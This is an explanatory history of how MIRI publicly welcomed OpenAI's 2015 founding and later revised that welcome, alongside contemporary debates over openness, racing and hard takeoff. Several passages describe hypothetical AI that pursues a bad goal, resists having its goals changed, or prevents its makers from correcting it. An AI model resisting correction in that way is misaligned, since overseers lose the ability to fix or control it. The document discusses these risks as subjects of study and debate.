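# How MIRI responded to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015, and how it later revised that response

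## What were MIRI and OpenAI in December 2015?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence, welcomed it the same day in a blog post, *OpenAI and other news* (2015). Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote the post. In November 2021 he added a correction explaining that the welcome had expressed his optimism at the time and left out his pessimism, and people at MIRI have since called the founding of OpenAI harmful. In 2015 the two organizations shared a worry about advanced AI, some acquaintances and a couple of donors, but they differed greatly in funding and methods.

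### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, the founders originally wanted to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed then that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Within about three years he had dropped that assumption, and the institute turned to the problem he called Friendly AI, which the field now calls alignment.

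Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The standard illustration comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a system that manages a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and that turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, retells the story and adds that the machine could do this even if it understood what people want, because it pursues exactly the goal its programmers gave it, and that goal was a bad one. A related problem is that a system with a goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, since the change would keep the system from reaching it. MIRI and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell won a grant to work on this problem soon after OpenAI's launch.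 MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) calls a system without any such incentive "corrigible".

For years the institute put much of its effort into public outreach. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and Yudkowsky's essays on human reasoning grew into the community blog LessWrong. By April 2013 the institute had handed the Summit to another organization, spun off its rationality training and taken its present name. That month Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013).

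The reasons were practical. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach, and they had a prestige that MIRI could not match. Research on strategy, meaning how AI is likely to develop and what anyone can usefully do about it, was hard to buy because few people could do it well and it rested on assumptions that other academics did not share. A clearly stated math problem, by contrast, could interest a mathematician who had no fear of AI. As evidence, Muehlhauser cited Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on MIRI's blog. A year later, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) cut outreach and strategy again and left most of both to other groups. Whether a new AI laboratory would do good or harm was a strategy question, and by 2015 MIRI had twice decided to do less strategy research.

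MIRI instead worked on problems remote from the machine learning of the day. One was logical uncertainty, the question of what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or disproved. If two claims about the output of a computation exclude each other, their probabilities should not add up to more than 1. A reasoner that has seen enough digits of π should also guess that 8s and 3s turn up equally often, even without a proof. According to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), the researchers found one algorithm that met the first requirement and another that met the second, but the two seemed to preclude each other.

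Muehlhauser left in the spring of 2015 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker connected with GiveWell, and Soares succeeded him at the start of June. Soares had first attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and had been a research fellow for a little over a year. *Taking the reins at MIRI* (So8res, 2015), which Soares posted on LessWrong under that username, describes the job as Soares's first professional leadership role and a larger research team as a top priority.

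MIRI's research team grew from three people in July 2015 to five by December, and a sixth researcher, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, joined the day after OpenAI's launch. MIRI relied on donations. It planned to spend about $1,825,000 a year and had enough money for twelve months (MIRI 2015). A summer appeal had raised $631,957 from 263 people. The winter appeal opened on 1 December, ten days before the news of OpenAI, and raised roughly $350,000 from 175 donors by the end of the month. By MIRI's later count, contributions for all of 2015 came to $1,584,109, 28 percent more than the year before, even though the investor Peter Thiel, a major backer for a decade, stopped giving that year. Thiel was listed among OpenAI's first funders. Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, was already indirectly funding a small part of MIRI's work through a grants program described below.

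### The blog and the newsletter

MIRI had kept a blog since 2007. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first monthly newsletter posted there to July 2012. The blog also carried new papers, fundraising appeals, and reviews of the institute's year, in which the director graded its progress with some candor. MIRI also used the blog for argument. It published 54 interviews with experts and 15 strategy analyses in 2014, and another 11 analyses in 2015, so its retreat from strategy was only partial.

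MIRI's newsletter listed research results, news about the institute, and links to events elsewhere. Muehlhauser, the executive director, signed it at the beginning of 2015. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) opened by thanking the more than 80 donors who had completed a $200,000 fundraising challenge. By December 2016 the newsletter's author was Rob Bensinger, who ran MIRI's research communications (*MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*).

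MIRI's *2013 in Review* reported 10,024 subscribers in December 2013 and about 28,600 website visitors a month. Most of the people MIRI hoped to reach this way seem to have been supporters already. In the same review, Muehlhauser judged that talking about superintelligence to strangers at networking events had achieved next to nothing, because they lacked too much of the background, whereas short updates on social media were worth the effort for keeping existing supporters engaged. MIRI also said it expected general outreach to bring in more donors and recruits in the long run. Anyone who uses its posts from these years as evidence of what its staff believed has to allow for these aims, since the posts were written for supporters, some of whom were deciding that month whether to donate.

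### The conference in Puerto Rico

Some of OpenAI's future leaders and MIRI's staff attended the same conference eleven months before OpenAI launched. The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark, held the conference, on the future of AI, in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the program in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Musk spoke on the Sunday afternoon in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. The group photograph shows Soares, Muehlhauser and Ilya Sutskever, who would become OpenAI's research director. The participants' biographies in Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* list Sutskever as a research scientist at Google. They do not include Sam Altman or Greg Brockman, the other two central figures in OpenAI's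 launch.

The organizers admitted no journalists and barred people from repeating each other's remarks without permission, so accounts of the mood come only from those who chose to describe it. An open letter followed on 11 January, asking for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Musk all signed. Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. MIRI won about $300,000 of that money.

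Soares described the gathering in MIRI's July post *An Astounding Year*. Soares had expected to argue about whether smarter-than-human machines were dangerous at all, but the attendees quickly agreed that hard problems lay ahead and wanted to work on them together. Soares called the atmosphere "electric" and the conference a turning point, and guessed that some people would one day see it as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment. MIRI had since been in friendly contact with several AI companies, including Google's DeepMind. The post also lists Altman among the prominent people who now cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a guide to the questions worth asking.

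This message went to backers just before a fundraising drive, which is a reason to discount it a little. GiveWell, whose staff had also attended, was more guarded in August. It was unsure how far the letter's signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI, which was MIRI's subject. Still, the money and the new contacts were real. By the time OpenAI was founded in December, Soares had spent most of a year watching people in the AI industry come closer to sharing MIRI's concerns.

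### OpenAI as its founders announced it

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that aimed to advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. Its co-chairs were Musk and Altman, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator. Sutskever was research director, and Brockman, who had held the same post at the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The other founding members were seven engineers and scientists, including Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Donors had committed a total of $1 billion. They included Musk, Altman, Brockman, Thiel, Amazon's cloud-computing business and the investor Reid Hoffman.

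That is about 550 times MIRI's planned annual budget. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap between the two organizations, since OpenAI's founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the sum in the next few years, and at launch it had nine technical staff to MIRI's five researchers. But the nine were already well known in machine learning, and Fortune (2015) described the group as a who's who of artificial intelligence.

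OpenAI also meant to do a different kind of work from MIRI. Its founders placed their hopes in deep learning, in which researchers design a general structure that adapts to data instead of writing a separate algorithm for each problem. Their examples of its success were object recognition in images, machine translation and speech recognition. All of these are products of capabilities research, which is work on making AI systems able to do more, whatever their goals. Halving a translation program's mistakes, for example, improves its capabilities but doesn't show how to give a machine good goals. GiveWell's impression in 2015 was that machine learning had come much further in acquiring knowledge than in acquiring appropriate goals.

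The long-term goal of such research is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. OpenAI made the same point, recalling that researchers had once expected chess to reveal the secret of human-level intelligence, but found that searching through a huge number of moves was enough to play it well. OpenAI gave no date for human-level AI. Ten days earlier, MIRI had acknowledged that smarter-than-human AI might be 50 or more years away.

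OpenAI's founders said little about danger. They wrote that human-level AI could do society damage that was hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly". Building it incorrectly was the problem that concerned MIRI, and using it incorrectly meant misuse by people, but the founders set out no plan of research on either. They were more definite about openness, the practice of publishing AI papers, code, patents or finished systems so that anyone, from students to rival companies, can use them. They said OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

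The founders wanted AI itself, as well as the research, to spread widely. The launch-day text, which Conn (2015) reproduced for the Future of Life Institute in *OpenAI Announced*, said AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIRI's welcome quoted the same words. The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" and reads "as possible".

Whether a developer can be both open and safe depends partly on what its rivals do. Competing developers face pressure to cut back on safety work to avoid being overtaken, a problem known as race dynamics. Suppose two companies would each like to test a new system for six months. If either suspects the other will release after three, it has a reason to release after two. This idea was familiar at MIRI well before OpenAI existed. *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of such a race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman,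 came out as a technical report in 2013, when Shulman was on MIRI's staff, and MIRI listed it among its publications for 2015.

A hard takeoff is a very fast rise of AI from below human ability to far above it, say in days or months, where people might have expected decades. It might leave too little time to find a system's faults by trial and error, which a slow rise would allow. In a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky had argued that a hard takeoff was possible. One of MIRI's reasons for starting early was that progress would probably accelerate once machines became good at tasks such as writing software. GiveWell pointed out that chess programs, by contrast, took decades to go from the level of a strong human player to beating everyone.

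## What did MIRI's blog and newsletter say about the launch, and what did they leave out?

Soares's 11 December post on MIRI's blog runs to about 400 words, and most of the first half covers topics other than OpenAI. Soares began with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge and three other universities had launched on 3 December with a $15 million grant. He then mentioned research jobs at a new center attached to institutes in Cambridge and Oxford, and encouraged anyone who had been following AI safety without getting involved to get in touch. Next he reported that Garrabrant was starting at MIRI the following day and that MIRI's winter fundraiser was close to its first target, the $150,000 it wanted in order to hold steady.

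Soares only then reached "the biggest news", the launch of OpenAI, a $1 billion nonprofit full of machine learning experts. He quoted three sentences of its announcement, about benefiting humanity, having no financial obligations and distributing AI broadly. He wrote that he had been talking with Altman and Brockman while they put their team together, and that they had shown a keen interest in making sure AI has a positive impact. He said MIRI looked forward to collaborating with them. He was excited to see OpenAI "joining the space" and optimistic that its arrival would lead to "promising new AI alignment research in addition to AI capabilities research".

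Soares expressed no reservations in the post. He did not ask whether publishing powerful methods might help careless developers, or whether a rich new laboratory might make its rivals hurry, although MIRI's people had known the argument about racing for years. He also did not quote the founders' promises about publishing and patents, or their warning about human-level AI. Readers who didn't click through learned about openness only from the laboratory's name and the phrase about distributing AI broadly.

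The basis for the optimism is also unclear. The launch text that Conn copied that day contains no plan for alignment research. Soares's hopes presumably came from the private conversations, but he passed on only the "keen interest" in a positive impact from those. Almost any AI laboratory could claim the same interest, even a company that builds software for reading X-rays and may never do any alignment research.

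### A word that later disappeared

Soares quoted the words "as is possible safely", which OpenAI later shortened to "as possible". The longer wording also appears in Popular Science's report on the launch, *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the launch, so Soares copied the sentence correctly. OpenAI's page is still dated 11 December 2015 and does not mention the edit.

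The date of the edit is uncertain, but OpenAI seems more likely to have made it after 11 December, since MIT Technology Review still had the longer version on 12 December. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated 11 December, already has the shorter wording, which might mean that OpenAI changed the page within hours. But the writer had joined the phrase, with an ellipsis, to a sentence from a different part of the announcement, and may have trimmed it to fit.

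The promise to spread AI that Soares read on OpenAI's page had a condition attached, which could have given some comfort to a reader worried about openness. The condition has since been edited out, so anyone who now compares the page with MIRI's post could wrongly conclude that he let an unconditional promise pass without comment. The edit is poor evidence that OpenAI lost interest in safety. Its mission statement for 2016, which the programmer Simon Willison found in its tax filings, still included helping the world "build safe AI technology". In that statement OpenAI also promised to distribute AI's benefits widely, whereas at launch it had promised to distribute AI itself. This is a large difference for people worried about dangerous systems, because a developer can share a system's benefits without releasing the system.

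### The newsletters

MIRI (2015) covered the Leverhulme Centre and the fundraiser in its December newsletter but not OpenAI, probably because the newsletter went out before the launch. OpenAI first appeared in the January issue, which Bensinger put together and the Future of Life Institute (2016) republished. In two sentences, Bensinger reported that Altman and Musk had brought together leading researchers to form a $1 billion nonprofit, and linked to Karpathy on its plans and to Altman and Musk on the background. Bensinger neither praised nor criticized OpenAI, and did not repeat Soares's hopes for alignment research or collaboration. Bensinger made no remark about safety in that item, but in the next one quoted two Google executives on the need for practices that would "avoid undesirable outcomes" from AI.

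MIRI published its *February 2016 Newsletter* (2016) on 6 February. The full text, which the Future of Life Institute also carried, has one line about OpenAI, which links to a Reddit session where OpenAI's researchers answered questions. A parenthesis adds that Yudkowsky "also chimes in" but doesn't report what he wrote. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI May 2016 Newsletter* (2016) links to a *Wired* article about OpenAI, again without comment.

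This doesn't show much, because the news section was a list of links and most of the entries were just as bare. But the newsletter did occasionally include a judgment, as when the February issue called the 5–0 win of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the European Go champion "a major break from trend".

Bensinger may have been franker in conversation. *Confusion on OpenAI's relationship to the field of AI safety* (2016), a post on a personal blog that March, names Bensinger and the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna among people who had told the blogger that OpenAI did not seem likely to work on AI safety in the near future. This surprised the blogger, who had listed OpenAI among the organizations working on safety a month earlier because Musk and Altman had discussed the risks in interviews. The blogger now planned to remove OpenAI from the list or add caveats. A commenter recalled talking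 with Sutskever a few months before and getting the impression that people at OpenAI were interested in safety but did not plan to work on it in their first year or two. These accounts are second-hand, and Bensinger's remarks to a blogger were not a statement of MIRI's position. But if the commenter understood Sutskever correctly, OpenAI had no immediate plans for the research that Soares had welcomed.

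### The thread on LessWrong

LessWrong readers raised doubts about openness almost at once. In a thread begun on the day of the launch, one commenter objected that deep learning research with freely available results "doesn't sound like it would accelerate Friendly AI relative to AI as a whole". The comparison matters because, if the danger is that powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to give it good goals, a laboratory that speeds up AI in general leaves less time to work that out. The commenter also wrote that the founders didn't seem to know what they were doing but, after a complaint about the tone, changed this to say that their strategy might be counterproductive.

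Others criticized an answer Altman had given in an interview. Asked whether open AI would empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman had replied that many AIs working together would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as the good majority of humans does now. One reader objected that if an evil machine turns the planet into gray goo, a second machine can't do much except change the color of the goo. Another argued that not every attack has a defense and that defenses often cost far more, giving the example of a bomber who can pick the least protected building while the defender has to protect them all. Readers also compared open AI to handing out biological weapons and to giving everybody a nuclear reactor and instructions for a bomb.

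OpenAI also had defenders in the thread. One thought that many slightly superhuman AIs would probably be safer than a single one, provided that no hard takeoff let one get far ahead of the rest. Another believed that the founders were trying to avoid an arms race, and that another billion dollars would not speed up machine learning much because the field already had plenty of money but was short of talented people. A third noted that the licenses OpenAI seemed likely to use would not force it to keep publishing if it later decided publishing was unwise.

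Some readers in this argument took reassurance from Soares's post, though they knew almost nothing about MIRI's conversations with OpenAI. One linked to it and remarked that, according to Soares, "there will be some collaboration" between OpenAI and MIRI. Soares had said only that MIRI was looking forward to some. Another reader, who felt that OpenAI's founders were making a lot of choices without thinking them through, was glad to hear that MIRI was in touch with them and hoped that "the end will be better than the beginning". The commenter who doubted that money would speed up the field also counted on OpenAI working with MIRI to push safety research ahead of the rest.

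### The correction of November 2021

Almost six years later, Soares struck out the post's sentence about being excited and optimistic and added a note at the bottom. He wrote that the sentence was potentially misleading in two ways about what he had believed at the time.

One was that he had written the sentence from optimism alone, although, if he remembered correctly, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" about OpenAI. The other was an unintended ambiguity. He had meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organization and that he hoped it would also do a good amount of alignment research, but his words could also suggest that he was hoping for a lot of both.

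Soares's correction is narrow. He did not say what he had been pessimistic about, why he had kept it out of the post, or whether he had thought in 2015 that OpenAI would do more harm than good. "A bunch" sounds like more than "some", but such casual wording is only weak evidence that the pessimism was the larger part. He did not retract what he had written about the talks with Altman and Brockman or about future collaboration.

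Soares's account of the ambiguity is easy to believe, because anyone can check it against the sentence and OpenAI's announcement, which plainly described a deep learning laboratory. His account of his feelings needs more caution, and he hedged it himself with "IIRC". By 2021 people at MIRI thought much worse of OpenAI, so early doubts had become more flattering to claim, and people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. On the other hand, Soares was admitting to his own readers that he had misled them, which is uncomfortable to volunteer, and nobody else was in a position to know. The note is good evidence that he had real doubts in December 2015, but weak evidence of how strong they were.

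### Why the doubts stayed out

Soares gave no motive in the note, so any explanation of the omission is inference. Haste has the most direct support, since Soares called the ambiguity accidental and had published on the day of the launch. But haste explains unclear wording better than it explains leaving out half of his opinion. Adding "I also have some worries" would have taken almost no time, and the launch is unlikely to have caught him unprepared, since he had been talking to the founders while they assembled their team.

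The fundraiser is another possible explanation. Some of MIRI's funding had ties to OpenAI's backers. *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014) reports that Thiel had pledged $150,000 outright to the previous year's campaign and another $100,000 to match other people's gifts. By December 2015 he was also among OpenAI's donors. Grants funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project were due to cover about $100,000 of MIRI's costs in 2016. MIRI estimated that it would need to raise close to $2 million a year by mid-2017 to keep growing as planned, so it had reason to avoid annoying rich people interested in AI.

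An alarmed post, though, would probably have brought in more small gifts from ordinary donors than a friendly one did. One LessWrong reader reasoned in the thread that a gift to MIRI had become much less valuable if OpenAI was going to do the same work, but that MIRI needed money more urgently than ever if OpenAI was going to speed up AI without much thought for safety. Another reader, who had compared OpenAI's plan to giving everyone bioweapons, reported raising a quarterly donation to MIRI by 5 percent of income. If money influenced what Soares wrote, he was more likely hoping to keep a few large donors.

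That leaves courtesy and the wish to keep some influence over OpenAI, which are hard to tell apart. Soares hoped to work with the founders, and publicly listing worries on the day of their launch would have been an awkward start. He later explained, in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, that he had praised parts of a draft by Altman largely to reinforce whatever person or process had produced its more reasonable paragraphs. But he set out his disagreements next to that praise, so a wish to encourage OpenAI cannot explain why the 2015 welcome included no disagreements.

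Reluctance to criticize AI companies was certainly common in the field later. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, blames an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" for letting alignment researchers drift into helping the companies build more capable systems. The essayist admits to voting down a critical post, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. The essay is about the field in general, mostly in later years, and doesn't discuss MIRI's welcome of OpenAI. But the same fear would fit Soares's position in December 2015 well, when access to the founders was almost his only means of influencing them.

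It therefore seems most likely that Soares was being polite and hoped to have some influence. That motive is forgivable, and everything he reported about OpenAI in the post may have been true. But by his own account he left half of his opinion out of the welcome, and he should have included it because readers would use the post to decide how worried to be.

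## What worries about openness and racing were voiced in 2015 and 2016?

Critics of OpenAI's founding had two separate worries. The first was that if a careful developer published its methods, careless developers could use them too. The second was that a rich new laboratory would give its rivals a reason to hurry, even if it kept its methods secret.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful team is twelve months ahead of a rival that does no safety testing. The team can finish its system, spend six months on safety tests and still release it six months before the rival is ready. If the team publishes its results as it goes, the rival finishes at the same time and releases at once, while the careful team still has six months of tests to do. Suppose instead that the team keeps everything secret, but a new laboratory opens and comes within three months of it. The team would again lose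 its lead if it spent six months on tests, even though nobody has published anything.

### The founders' case for many AIs

Altman and Musk defended openness in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, published on the day of the launch. Levy's opening paragraph, copied in the blog post *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (pbokelly, 2015), presents OpenAI as one more entrant in a field where Google, Apple, Facebook and even car companies were already scrambling to hire researchers. In the long excerpts quoted in Scott Alexander's reply, described below, they discuss openness and hardly touch on racing.

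Musk told Levy that some people favored many AIs and others a small number, and that many was probably better, especially if each AI served as an extension of somebody's will. Altman wanted AI to be free to everyone, and feared "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would be open source so that everyone could use it, not just Google.

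The founders worried that a single dominant AI might go wrong, or that a single bad person might get hold of it. They reasoned that if many AIs of similar strength existed, the others could contain either threat. Altman's answer about Dr. Evil, which LessWrong's readers had mocked, was based on this reasoning. Musk said the founders had debated that question "quite a bit".

Dividing power among many people, a long-respected safeguard, works with AI only if the AIs are about equally strong and their owners can control them, and the founders gave Levy no reason to expect either condition to hold.

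### Alexander's reply

Six days after the launch, Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with many readers in the LessWrong community, argued against both assumptions in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He did not write for MIRI, but he shared several of its premises and referred his readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the details.

Alexander imagines two AI developers. Dr. Good understands that badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test a system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good, whose lead would then leave time for testing. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch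 the machine on, and the most careless person in the world determines how fast everyone moves.

The argument so far shows only that the careless developer builds advanced AI first. Alexander's conclusion that this would be catastrophic also depends on a hard takeoff and an unsolved control problem.

Alexander agreed that if AI improved slowly, there would probably be many AIs of similar strength, which people could adjust until they worked well, and he thought OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. In a hard takeoff, however, so little time would separate the first useful AI from one beyond anybody's control that it would hardly matter how many people had copies of the early version. As evidence that this could happen, he pointed out that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He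 also thought that human intelligence was limited by rather silly things, such as the width of the birth canal. Researchers who had worked out the basic principles of a mind as clever as a cow's might only need to simulate more neurons to match a human's, and still more to surpass it.

The evolutionary comparison is weaker than it looks. Human brains changed little between the spear and the bomb. People accumulated knowledge and passed it on, which took a great many of them thousands of years, so this is a poor model for a machine that becomes a genius in a month. The guess about adding neurons was better, since OpenAI (2024) recalled that its leaders had realized by early 2017 that AGI would take vast quantities of computing power. But progress that depends on buying more computers need not be sudden.

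On control, Alexander complained that the founders and Levy kept discussing who would "use" a superhuman AI, as if it were a microwave. He argued that programs rarely do what their programmers want the first time. Even after years of work and tens of millions of users, Google Maps still occasionally suggested driving off a cliff. Google could quietly patch that, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not let them patch it, and testing it when it was only as intelligent as a cow might not reveal what it would do at a superhuman level. Alexander said he would "cry tears of joy" if Dr. Evil turned out to have a usable degree of control over the first superintelligence, because that was more than he thought anyone had a right to expect.

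The conclusion needs both premises, as the invented example shows. If AI improves slowly, the rival's untested system will be only a little stronger than earlier ones, so its faults will do limited damage and people will have time to correct them. If control is easy, the careful team's six months of tests were unnecessary. If there is neither a hard takeoff nor a control problem, openness is a gain, because many people get obedient AIs of similar strength and nobody can dominate everyone else by monopolizing the technology.

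In one mixed case, a hard takeoff with easy control, whoever finishes first could overpower everybody, and Alexander thought this was a reason not to give Dr. Evil the research. He said little about the other, a slow takeoff with control unsolved, which is harder to judge. Publishing would still help careless developers, but it would also let many outsiders look for faults while those faults were fairly harmless.

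Alexander thought the gain from openness would be modest even in the favorable case. People had once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and governments can break up a company that grows too strong. Even if Google did take over the world, he did not think that would be comparable to the likely destruction of the human race. This is the most debatable part of the essay, because although extinction is obviously worse than a bad government, the comparison also depends on how likely each one is. Someone who thinks a hard takeoff improbable and a permanent tyranny fairly likely could accept everything else he wrote and still side with Altman.

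Alexander turns to racing only at the end. After speaking to some people in the field, he had the impression that competition was intensifying and teams were rushing ahead faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation", a gamble by Dr. Good to get ahead and leave room for at least some safety research. He therefore saw OpenAI more as a result of the race than as a cause of it, although a laboratory founded because of a race can still make the race worse. Emails that later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI partly support his reading. In May 2015, Altman had written to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

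### How OpenAI's leaders answered

Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI's founders. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for safety and might well increase the risk to the world, and that he would like to hear Musk's counter-arguments. He was not neutral, since DeepMind was OpenAI's main rival, but his question was fair. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the correspondence from the court documents.

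Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, who summarized the essay's argument accurately and did not dispute it. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person build the unsafe kind. He added that this person would need an overwhelming amount of hardware. He said OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis sent his email.

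OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had known all along that its mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The quotation in the main text of its post ends just before the remark about recruitment.

Three weeks before that email, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. He may already have been less absolute in private, since in November 2015 he had written to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The public heard about such exceptions in January 2016, when OpenAI's researchers answered questions on Reddit. Futurism published an edited selection of the answers.

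One questioner asked how well OpenAI's culture would help it recognize signs of danger, and what it would do if openness and safety conflicted. Brockman replied that the only fixed goal was to benefit humanity as a whole, and that everything else, including openness, was a tactic. He said that being quite open had the best impact for now, but that OpenAI would "prioritize safety" in an irreconcilable conflict. He did not explain how it would recognize signs of danger. Sutskever said that if OpenAI ever made a discovery that made it easy to build something malicious, it would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute the result. For the moment, OpenAI's ethics committee consisted of Musk and Altman.

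Sutskever also acknowledged the control problem. He described a capable robot whose reward function, the part of the program that scores how well it is doing, is itself a large neural network, and said that it might be hard to predict what such a robot would want. He said that solving this would matter "at some point" on the way to very capable AI. The research he announced for the near future was all on capabilities. It covered generative models, algorithms that infer other algorithms from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

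MIRI's newsletter mentioned Yudkowsky's comments in the session, but Futurism's selection does not include them, and a search elsewhere did not find them.

Some people worried about openness seem to have found OpenAI's answers reassuring. In March 2016, Krakovna responded to a petition for transparent AI in *Getting the word out about the petition*, a thread that Hibbard (2016) had started in an online group. She wrote that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous because laypeople might do harm with buggy code and bad actors might misuse code that lacked safeguards. She added that OpenAI took a similar view, and cited an interview with one of its researchers.

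A plan to stop sharing research later is better than a promise to publish everything forever, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI would have to notice in time that it was getting close to very powerful AI, and a hard takeoff is by definition the case with the least warning. It could not take back what it had already published. Once it stopped sharing, it might be the only one with a very powerful AI, which is roughly the situation Altman had told Levy he wanted to prevent. The plan also does not address the worry about racing.

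### Bostrom on kinds of openness

Bostrom treated the subject more patiently in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. The journal *Global Policy* published the paper in 2017, but MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, was already referring readers to Bostrom on openness in October 2016.

Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory can decide separately whether to be open about its source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, goals, and capabilities. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good, but that openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make the final stage of the race tighter, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in their computers and data.

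In a tight race, a careful leader can't pause or accept a slower AI without losing the lead. Bostrom supposed that a control method takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is working, and that a leader who stops for that long is overtaken by somebody less careful. Similarly, if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it and stay ahead. With enough competitors, at least one will probably proceed without adequate safeguards.

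Bostrom also disputed the founders' argument that many AIs would keep each other in check. Many AIs could all be dangerous to people, just as competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once existed. The AIs could also share a flaw, and openness makes this more likely, since laboratories that can copy each other's code have less reason to develop their own. This seems the best objection anyone made to the plan in these years, because it holds even if no single AI gets far ahead.

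Bostrom was less one-sided than Alexander, however. He thought openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolize the benefits of AI, and he quoted Musk's remark to Levy that the best defense against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". He expected more openness to do some good in the short and medium term by spreading useful techniques. He also noted that the leading companies already published a great deal, partly because the most talented young researchers want to make a name for themselves, which fits what Sutskever had written about recruitment. OpenAI's openness was therefore a smaller departure from normal practice than its name suggested, and Bostrom expected marginal increases in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development.

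### MIRI's answer in October 2016

MIRI (2016) gave its fullest statement about OpenAI from this period in a question session that opened on 12 October on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. A reader asked what MIRI thought of OpenAI, whether the two were competing for talent, and whether they might ever merge. Bensinger, who signed the answer, grouped OpenAI with DeepMind as mainly a capabilities organization, but one with an unusual interest in long-term safety. He added that it was too young for him to say much more.

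Bensinger called OpenAI's people collaborators, noting that MIRI had helped lead a safety discussion at an informal OpenAI conference and had contributed to OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. He was also "really happy" with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford. Elsewhere in the session, Bourgon listed Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, all by then at OpenAI, among the alignment researchers he followed. The alignment research that Soares had hoped for was starting to appear, and sooner than Bensinger had expected in March, if the blogger who talked to him reported him correctly.

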